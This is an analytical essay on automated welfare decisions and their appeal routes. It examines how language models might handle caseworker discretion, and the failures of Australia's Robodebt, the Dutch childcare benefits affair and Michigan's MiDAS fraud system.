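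If an agency uses a model to process thousands of files, many of the important choices will happen elsewhere. Suppose the rules let the agency accept a late form for "good reason", and a claimant was late because he was caring for his sick mother. A caseworker would decide whether that counts. With a language model, at least three other choices affect the answer:

- **The prompt.** Somebody writes the model's instructions. If they give hospital stays and bereavement as examples of a good reason, the model may be less receptive to care for a relative.
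- **The threshold.** Somebody decides how uncertain a case must be before a person sees it. If 10,000 forms are late each month, sending 5% to caseworkers gives 500 people a human reader, and sending 1% gives 100.
- **The supplier's defaults.** The company that trained the model has influenced how readily it believes an excuse. Unless the agency tests for this, it may not notice when an update makes the model stricter.

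This is an inference from how such systems work, not a finding about a particular benefits agency. But Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* that the machine-learning systems governments already buy frequently replace the discretion of policymakers or frontline staff with their own opaque logic.

Using a language model can restore attention to the individual case without restoring anyone's authority to make an exception. This matters most in unusual cases. Anastasopoulos (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* that algorithmic tools apply statistical patterns and can mishandle people who don't fit them. Language models may do better than older tools because they can read the explanation of why a case is unusual. But they may also give different answers when given the same file twice, which would bring back inconsistency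 without the local knowledge that might excuse it.

A judge or a member of parliament can read a prompt, which is an advantage over the old Dutch code. An agency could publish its instructions on late forms and let people argue about whether caring for a parent should be on the list. Readers would still need test results, because a model does not always follow instructions as their author expected.

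In the United States, Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, are due to have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI, as Axios reports. People can already lose benefits they qualify for because of small mismatches in the data, such as slightly different incomes on two applications. A caseworker with discretion might recognise that a mismatch is a harmless mistake, and so might a language model if its instructions allow for such mistakes.

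### What can a caseworker learn from a fluent plea?

The claimants in these examples presented their own cases, and officials drew conclusions from how they did it. There appears to be no direct study of how caseworkers respond when AI writes pleas of hardship, so what follows is inference.

Suppose 1,000 people return a form late, and 200 of them had a serious hardship. Without AI, 120 of those 200 write a persuasive letter, and so do 120 of the other 800. A caseworker who reads a persuasive letter can then raise their estimate of the chance of real hardship from 20% to 50%. If everyone has an AI agent and 95% of both groups write persuasively, the caseworker gets 950 persuasive letters, of which 190 come from people in hardship, so the chance is back to 20%. These numbers are invented, but in general a letter's style is informative only if people in hardship are more likely to write that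 way than people who are not.

The old signal was never very fair. In the example, 80 people with a serious hardship failed to write a persuasive letter, perhaps because they were ill, exhausted or not fluent in the language. An agent could help these people most. It could also ask about facts they didn't realise were relevant, such as the date they went into hospital. A caseworker can check such facts, so they remain useful however well the letter is written.

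Unintended signs of trouble are harder to replace. A confused answer, a missing page or a sudden change in handwriting might make an experienced caseworker pick up the phone. An agent that fills in every box and meets every deadline would prevent some crises, but it could also hide that its user is struggling. The agent could tell the agency if the user agreed, but people often have good reasons not to share their troubles with an office that can cut their benefits.

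Caseworkers could respond by relying more on conversations and home visits. These would recover some of the lost information but also bring back some of the old risks, since an official who meets a claimant can react to their accent or the car parked outside. Citizens may still want more human contact. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway in which people considered officials' technical expertise less important if those officials used AI. They also sometimes preferred officials who were more like themselves. The researchers interpret this as a greater wish for empathy and shared experience. The surveys did not test whether officials who share citizens' backgrounds make better decisions.

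## Why did Australia's Robodebt scheme run for years before its errors were corrected?

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts using a division that anyone with old payslips could check, whereas lawyers in Arkansas had to go to court to find out what the software there was doing. The Australian government still used the method to demand money from benefit recipients between July 2015 and November 2019. Government lawyers had advised against it before the scheme began, and an independent tribunal had rejected it many times by mid-2017.

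Robodebt is the popular name for a series of programmes meant to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS), later renamed Services Australia, ran them, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. Most of the evidence about what officials knew comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, which published its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out the findings chapter by chapter.

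### How averaging created false debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a single woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2017, then loses her job and claims Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, from January to June 2018. She correctly reports no earnings while on Newstart and gets the full rate. The tax office has only her employer's total for the whole year, A$26,000. Robodebt divided such totals evenly across the year, so it would credit her with earning A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no job.

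Under the Newstart income test for 2017–18, the first A$104 of fortnightly earnings did not affect the payment. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. Leaving aside supplements and credits, the imaginary A$1,000 therefore cuts her benefit by:

(150 × 0.50) + (746 × 0.60) = A$522.60 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$6,793.80, nearly everything she received, although she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty.

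Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount throughout the period on record, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand.

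Robodebt did not use machine learning, and its designers understood the formula. More transparent software, often proposed as the remedy for bad automated decisions, would have helped recipients, many of whom could not follow the letters they received. But officials could already tell that the system produced false debts, and they lacked a reason to stop. With a more complex system, the error would also be harder to find.

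### Who had to prove the debt

Before 2015, staff used averaging fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady. DHS also had legal powers to obtain fortnightly pay records, and staff investigated mismatches before raising a debt. The new scheme dropped that investigation. DHS officials promoted the change partly as a way to spare employers and other third parties paperwork.

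Robodebt left it to recipients to prove what they had earned. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment approving a class action settlement, describes the steps. The system sent a letter saying that the tax office's figures differed from what the person had reported, and asked them to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they did not reply, or could not produce enough payslips or bank statements, the system treated the averaged amounts as their real earnings and sent a second letter demanding repayment. The government could take unpaid debts from tax refunds or bank accounts.

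Some of the payslips were several years old. DHS had kept old mismatches that it should have destroyed under its own data-matching rules, and it planned to work through about 860,000 of them. In late 2016, parliament removed the six-year time limit on recovering benefit debts.

The scheme depended heavily on how it treated people who did not respond. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Some presumably ignored the letters, while others had moved house or were too ill to deal with them, but the system treated them all the same way.

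This also makes the department's early success rate hard to interpret. About 80% of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The true error rate could have been much higher, because the 80% included false debts against people who never saw the letter. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of people who got a first letter turned out to have no debt.

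That version also reintroduced some human involvement by requiring an employee, from February 2017, to complete a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. But deciding whether averaging was lawful was not part of the employee's role, and DHS still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

### Legal advice that nobody acted on

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that a debt based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. The department's officials told the Department of Human Services that the law would have to change. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that also mentioned the need for legislation.

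DHS officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal but kept averaging in the plan. The version that reached the cabinet's budget committee in March promised "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed the details. It also found that Morrison should have asked why legislation was no longer needed.

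Officials were under pressure to find savings, and the savings depended on income averaging. Once the government had counted those savings in its budget, anyone who raised the legal problem with averaging was also threatening to create a budget shortfall. The government had several more opportunities to correct the errors after that.

| Date | Legal advice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | DHS's own lawyers found only weak arguments for averaging | DHS did not seek independent advice |
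| January 2017 | A DSS lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort | Officials used the new advice to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS a draft advice against averaging | DSS paid the bill but never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a woman challenging her debt had good prospects | DHS took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
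| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised against averaging | The responsible minister learned of this five weeks later |

The Royal Commission concluded that the second advice of January 2017 was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced its author. Leaving legal advice in draft was a less conspicuous way to avoid acting on it, because nobody then had to tell the minister about it. The commission recommended that departments either finalise legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

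### Warnings from staff and the Ombudsman's investigations

Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, noticed that the new process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Campbell emailed staff the same day to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The commission found that this was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Like the nurses in Arkansas, Taylor could see the problem but had no power to make an exception or stop the scheme.

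Welfare groups, the staff union and many recipients complained too. By July 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The department examined individual cases, but neither Tudge nor the departments ordered a full review of the scheme.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS first withheld the 2014 advice. On 1 March it sent both that advice and the newer advice, and said that DHS had adjusted the process to address the earlier concerns. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission found that explanation dishonest. The head of DSS then signed a letter stating that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking whether it did. The Ombudsman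 relied on the letter and printed it with his April 2017 report, which criticised the scheme's planning and communication. Officials and ministers cited the report in support of the scheme for years afterwards.

The Ombudsman opened a follow-up investigation in October 2018, and the draft report he sent to DHS in February 2019 included a section on the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, by then the head of DHS, told him that there was no uncertainty about the legal position and that the section could affect a court case. He removed the section. Two weeks later, Leon received the government lawyers' advice that the woman in that case had good prospects, but she did not correct what she had told him.

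Departments misled the Ombudsman, but that only partly explains his failure. By March 2017 he had two conflicting pieces of legal advice, and in 2019 he removed the most important section of a report at the request of the agency he was investigating. An ombudsman cannot hold an agency to account if he has to accept its word on the central question. The commission recommended that department heads have a statutory duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the office get stronger powers to obtain information.

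### The tribunal decisions

Unlike the Ombudsman, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace a department's decision with its own. It heard benefit cases in two tiers. The first tier was free and did not publish its benefit decisions. Most people who used the tribunal had no lawyer.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and first-tier member of the tribunal, set aside a Robodebt decision. He concluded that averaged tax data could not prove that a person had been overpaid. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly pay records that it had the power to obtain. According to Murphy, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017.

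If DHS thought Carney's decision was wrong, it could appeal to the second tier and, if necessary, to a court. Otherwise, it had to stop averaging in other cases too. A DHS lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error that would justify an appeal. DHS accepted the result in that case but kept averaging other people's income.

The 29 decisions against averaging were a good reason for DHS to appeal and get a final answer. DHS had an argument for not changing its rules, since a first-tier decision settles only the case in front of the tribunal, not every tribunal member rejected averaging, and a large agency cannot rewrite its rules each time one member disagrees with it. But Murphy concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had either followed the decisions or appealed against them.

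Not appealing also kept the decisions unpublished. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the cases would have become public if either department had taken them to the second tier. The next recipient therefore could not find the winning argument, and an AI agent searching for precedents could not have found it either. DHS also did not tell other tribunal members about the decisions, even though government departments have a duty to help the tribunal reach the right result. In a 2018 case, DSS discontinued an appeal that, as a government lawyer had noted, would have made the question of legality public.

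Inside DHS, the tribunal decisions reached people who could have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, passed summaries to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017. But *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that she admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference, and a DHS lawyer there emailed his arguments to the chief lawyer as he spoke. Neither department had a system for spotting tribunal decisions that affected more than one person.

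The tribunal therefore corrected individual debts without correcting the scheme. Even if all 29 recipients had their debts cancelled completely, they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the people against whom the scheme eventually raised unlawful debts. The Royal Commission wrote that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. More appeals might have increased the pressure on the department, but it had already lost the same argument repeatedly without changing its practice.

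### Amato and the end of averaging

In February 2019 a recipient called Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Five days later, DHS recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. DHS had claimed A$2,754 from her, including a penalty for not replying to letters it had sent to an old address. It seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). In October 2019 the government's barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence.

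On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November, it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. The available information could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money, and the orders described the conclusion that she did as "irrational" in the legal sense, as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. The government closed what remained of the scheme on 30 June 2020.

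Amato's legal argument was much the same as the one Carney had accepted more than two and a half years earlier. But a Federal Court ruling would have been public, and DHS could not have confined it to one case. By then the Solicitor-General had also advised against averaging, and a law firm was preparing a class action. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate, but each threatened the whole scheme, whereas a defeat at the tribunal's first tier affected only one debt.

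### The cost and the settlements

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the unpaid debts. Some of these people had been paid incorrectly, and the government argued that some did owe money, but it could not use averaging to determine who they were or how much they owed.

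The scheme failed even to save money, with a net loss of about A$565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back.

The class action began on the day the government announced the end of averaging, and the parties settled a year later for A$112 million, including legal costs. The settlement was on top of the refunds and mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. About 394,000 people were due a share. Another 202,000 or so got nothing from it, mostly because DHS had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements they had supplied.

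When Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and remarked that, between a blunder and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". Recipients had settled without knowing about the withheld advice or the misleading statements to the Ombudsman, which the Royal Commission later uncovered. Their lawyers used the new evidence to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

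### Consequences for officials and departments

In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five officials. The NACC initially decided not to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. It opened an investigation in April 2025.

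The results came out in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

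These findings are consistent with the Royal Commission's broader criticism, because the NACC examined only whether six people's conduct in a few specific events met the legal definition of corruption. Most of the conduct that kept Robodebt going, such as leaving a ruling unread or legal advice in draft, would fall far short of that definition.

The Australian Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Many of those most responsible had already left the public service, which limited what discipline could achieve. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal findings against former staff.

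The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, including one for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. But accepting a recommendation in principle commits the government to very little. The evidence of change is firmer in the areas where the NACC found corruption. The NACC reported that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

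A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, with stronger powers to escalate cases that raise wider issues. Departments may still not learn from its decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that account for nearly all of the tribunal's cases. All four were willing to share lessons from the tribunal, but only two, not including Services Australia, had an agency-wide strategy for doing so.

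The report's postscript describes a new dispute about old benefit debts, this one over income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. In August 2024, a tribunal decision cast doubt on how DSS was recalculating those debts. In October, DSS announced, publicly this time, that it would keep reviewing them according to its own interpretation of the law.

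## Why did appeals fail parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair?

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents who appealed often lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law. In Australia, by contrast, a tribunal repeatedly rejected Robodebt's method, but the department kept using it.

Childcare benefit refunds working or studying parents part of the cost of registered childcare. The poorest families could get back up to 96% and the richest a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents had to pay the rest as a "personal contribution". The Benefits department of the tax office paid the benefit in advance and worked out the exact amount after the year ended, so it often had to ask parents to repay some of the money. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment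 was responsible for the policy.

Accounts of the affair often run together three separate problems:

| | All-or-nothing reading | Group investigations | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it affected | How much a parent had to repay | Whose payments stopped before anyone had looked at their case | Which applications officials checked by hand |
| Who was behind it | The Benefits department, from 2009 | Senior tax officials, who stepped it up in 2013 | The Benefits department, from 2013 |
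| What software did | Nothing that shaped the rule | Searched databases for people linked to a suspected fraud | Scored every application |

### A small fault and a full repayment

The Benefits department, not the law, required parents who made a mistake to repay everything. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, traces this rule to a choice the department made in 2009. The department had asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero if a parent had not paid the personal contribution. He replied that this was only "arguable", and that the department could set a lower amount instead and should judge each case on its merits. The department chose zero anyway because it believed that these parents were committing fraud, and it later applied the rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

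Suppose a family's childcare cost €15,000 a year and the state covered 96% of it, or €14,400. The parents owed the other €600 but paid only €400. If the department had based the benefit on the €14,800 the provider actually received, the family would have been entitled to €14,208 and had to repay €192. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they had to repay the full €14,400, although that money had already gone to the provider. Poorer families had received more benefit, so they generally faced the largest debts. Amnesty International reports that these could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

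Officials also lacked a general power to make exceptions. When the government drafted the law in 2004, its legal advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had to work by fixed routine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

Families who could not repay could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their income. If they still owed money after two years, they could stop paying, though the tax office could deduct the remainder from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years. The tax office refused these plans to anyone it suspected of malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments or risk losing their car or home. For the family in the example, the instalments would be €600 a month.

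Between 2012 and 2019, the tax office applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check in 2020 found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of that year, because the tax office had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents its grounds. A memo from February 2016 proposed clearing 7,000 requests for payment plans by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without looking into their cases. Amnesty International says the tax office did use this threshold, but the inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

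### Stopping payments to whole groups

In 2013, the Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. The fraud did not involve childcare benefit, but it made politicians much keener to tackle all benefit fraud. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back each year by reducing incorrect payments. It also set up an anti-fraud team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch people who organised large-scale fraud.

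In practice, the team often pursued organisers through their customers. If it suspected a childminding agency, the Benefits department could stop the payments of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them. Senior officials assumed that 80% of such a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but they had no figures to support this. In 2015 they noted that they should raise the problem of the innocent 20% with politicians, but the item later disappeared from their list.

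The best-known investigation, CAF 11, found no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency, but the parents still had to go through the strict checks. Peter Veld, who ran the tax office when the team started, testified that he had thought the approach required that people could get wrong decisions corrected. The inquiry found that this was almost impossible for the parents.

### What the risk model told officials

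The risk model chose applications for a manual check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, explains how it worked:

1. The Benefits department trained the model on earlier applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare.
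3. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. By the department's own account, officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down the list.
5. An official examined the application and often asked the parent for documents. The parent might have to wait for the new payment in the meantime.

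The official did not know why the model had chosen a case. A parent whose childcare was far from home might have had a simple explanation, but the official would not have known to ask for it.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score, although it could not produce a high score by itself. The tax office said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the authority could confirm its use from documents for March 2016 to October 2018. The department dropped it after retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority concluded that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's eligibility depends on the right to live in the Netherlands, which the model did not use.

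Under the all-or-nothing reading, an official who found one missing signature during a manual check could reclaim a year's benefit. If the department had reclaimed only the amount in error, a parent whom the model unfairly selected for a check would have faced some paperwork and perhaps a small bill. The rule was harsh on everybody, but the model exposed foreign parents to it more often. The rule may also have influenced the model, because its examples of incorrect applications came from the department's own past decisions.

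### Objections and incomplete files

Parents who disagreed with a decision first had to file an objection, the Dutch form of internal review, with the Benefits department. Many did not know what to object to. When they asked which document was missing or which information was wrong, they often got no answer, according to Amnesty International. The department was also legally required to give parents a second chance to send documents, as the National Ombudsman pointed out in 2017, but it did not do so in all types of case until 2020.

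The House of Representatives' inquiry found that the department took far too long to decide objections and that the reviewers were not independent enough of the officials who had made the original decisions. The delays did the most damage in the group investigations, because the payments had already stopped. A slow review leaves a family without money for childcare, and a parent may then have to give up work.

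The inquiry criticised how officials handled information, including the files they compiled for court cases. Officials had left material out or supplied it late to achieve a particular legal or political outcome. A judge who receives only part of a file may not realise that a parent did send the missing contract.

Many appeals never got a ruling. People withdrew 21.2% of them before the hearing and another 5.1% at or after it, according to district court figures discussed by Schuurmans (2021). Some parents may have withdrawn because the tax office gave in, and others because they were exhausted, so the figures don't show how many good cases the courts missed.

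Some officials recognised the injustice. In March 2017, the technical coordinator, a senior specialist in the department, wrote a memo that set out the department's mistakes in CAF 11 and argued for compensation. Managers did not follow this advice, and nobody told the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, about it. In August, the Ombudsman also recommended compensation. A month later, Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later described as idiotic.

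### How the highest court reinforced the strict reading

The Council of State advises the government on new laws, as it did on the hardship clause, and a separate division of the Council is the highest court for benefit cases. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that this division followed the all-or-nothing line from 2011 until October 2019.

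The Benefits department itself chose the strict reading of the law, sought the courts' approval for it, and then treated it as something the law required. In 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted parents at one childcare agency to pay only their missing contributions. On 19 December the court let full recovery stand. His officials advised him that he no longer had a legal alternative, and he gave way.

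In 2014, tax officials suggested reclaiming only the unpaid contributions. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, opposed any change, and the idea went no further. A court ruling against the tax office would have forced the change, but each ruling in its favor made the law look more settled.

Lower courts mostly followed the strict line. According to the courts' own reviews, described in *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021), most judges had seen little room for a milder approach, even when they considered the result disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line.

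The highest court sometimes ruled for parents. By August 2017 it had condemned the way the department stopped payments in the CAF 11 group investigation. But it left the all-or-nothing reading in place, so a parent who won on the stopped payments could still lose a year's benefit over a missing document.

Pressure from outside the courts did much to end the policy. Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led the tax office to re-examine CAF 11, and in June 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, realised that the evidence against the parents in that case had been too weak. On 9 October, he and a colleague decided to work out a proportionate rule. The court abandoned its strict line two weeks later, on 23 October.

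The court's first public response to the inquiry was defensive. In January 2021 its president, Van Ettekoven (2021), called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. The court then reviewed its own part in the affair, with guidance from an outside committee. In November 2021 the Raad van State (2021), as the council is called in Dutch, presented the results to parliament. The court regretted that it had changed course too late, apologised to the parents, and acknowledged in a letter that they had "deserved better legal protection".

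### How much harm did the algorithm do?

The main investigations explain the failure of appeals differently, partly because they examined different things. Amnesty International is the most critical of the model. It describes the model's use of citizenship as racial profiling and argues that accountability was impossible because the system was self-learning and even its users could not see how it worked. But it also calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair.

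The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found discrimination but avoided the term ethnic profiling, because the department held no data on race or ethnicity. The authority reported that the CAF team did not use the model to choose its cases, though the team occasionally looked up the scores of people it was already investigating.

The 2020 parliamentary inquiry concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and criticised the legislation, the tax office and the courts. Its remit excluded risk profiles, so its findings are weak evidence that the model did little harm. The second inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice", 2024), examined how the affair could have happened and also blamed members of parliament and the press. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), one of the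 report's main findings was that the authorities treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

That seems to contradict the data protection authority, which found that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. But officials also searched by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they requested data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The tax office has admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The discrimination therefore went beyond the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports.

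The dates and numbers are also evidence that the model was not the main cause of the debts. The strict reading began four years before the model. If the model sent officials 100 applications a month, they received about 7,200 in the six years to 2019. Even if all of them had led to wrongful debts, they would account for fewer than half of the 19,000 parents who had received compensation by June 2021. The real number may have been higher, since the department's own account mentions no monthly limit. Without the model, fewer foreign parents would probably have faced a check, but those who did would have owed just as much.

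### Fines and the slow compensation scheme

The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million on 7 December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million on 12 April 2022 over a register of suspected fraudsters, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament that the first amount combined three fines, two of which the authority had increased because the tax office had discriminated. The fines punished the misuse of data but did not cancel anybody's debt.

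In August 2025, the data protection authority asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against the European Union's limits on automated decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The tax office was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows.

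Once the government agreed to compensate a small group, the 287 CAF 11 parents, it paid fairly quickly, reaching 280 of them by 24 December 2019. The Ombudsman had recommended compensation more than two years earlier. The wider scheme was much harder to run. After the 2020 inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward, and some 23,000 were still waiting for money or for a decision on whether they qualified.

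Amnesty International attributes the early delays in compensation to poor cooperation between authorities, changing political demands and a procedure so complicated that it was seen as nearly unworkable. It also criticises the fixed sum for ignoring individual circumstances and the discrimination itself. A fixed sum is quick to pay, but it may be far too little for a family that lost its home. Calculating each family's actual loss requires reconstructing many years of events, which is slower when files are incomplete. The tax office's poor record-keeping may therefore have hurt the same parents in both their appeals and their compensation claims.

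In February 2024, more than four years after the court changed course, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Money also cannot repair some of the harm. More than 1,600 children of affected parents had been taken into care, though that number does not show how often the debts were the reason. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses at the second inquiry, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

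## Would AI agents for claimants have caught these errors sooner?

Dutch parents, Australian benefit recipients and home-care patients in Arkansas could all challenge the state's decisions about them. Most never did, and many who tried failed. AI agents that draft appeals at almost no cost would presumably have led more people to try. None of these people had such an agent, so what follows is inference from how the systems worked.

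Six failures recur in these cases and in a fourth, an American unemployment benefit system called MiDAS.

| Failure | Where it happened | What a claimant's agent could have done | What would have stood in its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence read as admission | Robodebt, MiDAS | Watch for letters and reply in time | Letters sent to an old address or unused account |
| Burden of proof reversed | Robodebt, MiDAS | Collect payslips and redo the sums | Records that nobody had kept |
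| Reasons withheld | Arkansas, the Dutch affair, MiDAS | Request the file and check it against the rules | A cause that appears nowhere in the file |
| Recovery before review | Robodebt, the Dutch affair, MiDAS | Dispute the debt sooner | The agency's power to take the money anyway |
| Appeals won one at a time | Robodebt, MiDAS | File more appeals and compare results | An agency that keeps using the method |
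| Reviewers bound to the same wrong rule | The Dutch affair | Find the few judges who disagreed | The highest court |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Agents would have helped most in Michigan. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When the software flagged a claim as suspicious, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It recorded fraud if the claimant didn't return the form or ticked certain answers, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). An earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes a ten-day deadline and a form that didn't explain why the agency was suspicious.

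The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. The state could demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. A first review of 22,427 cases found that 93% of the decisions were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The full results, in State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), show somewhat lower error rates. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, and nobody had appealed any of them. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of all fraud findings from the period.

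Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they heard on appeal, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% include findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all were outright wins for claimants. Still, an agent could have helped thousands of people just by noticing the finding and filing a protest within 30 days, even without a brilliant argument.

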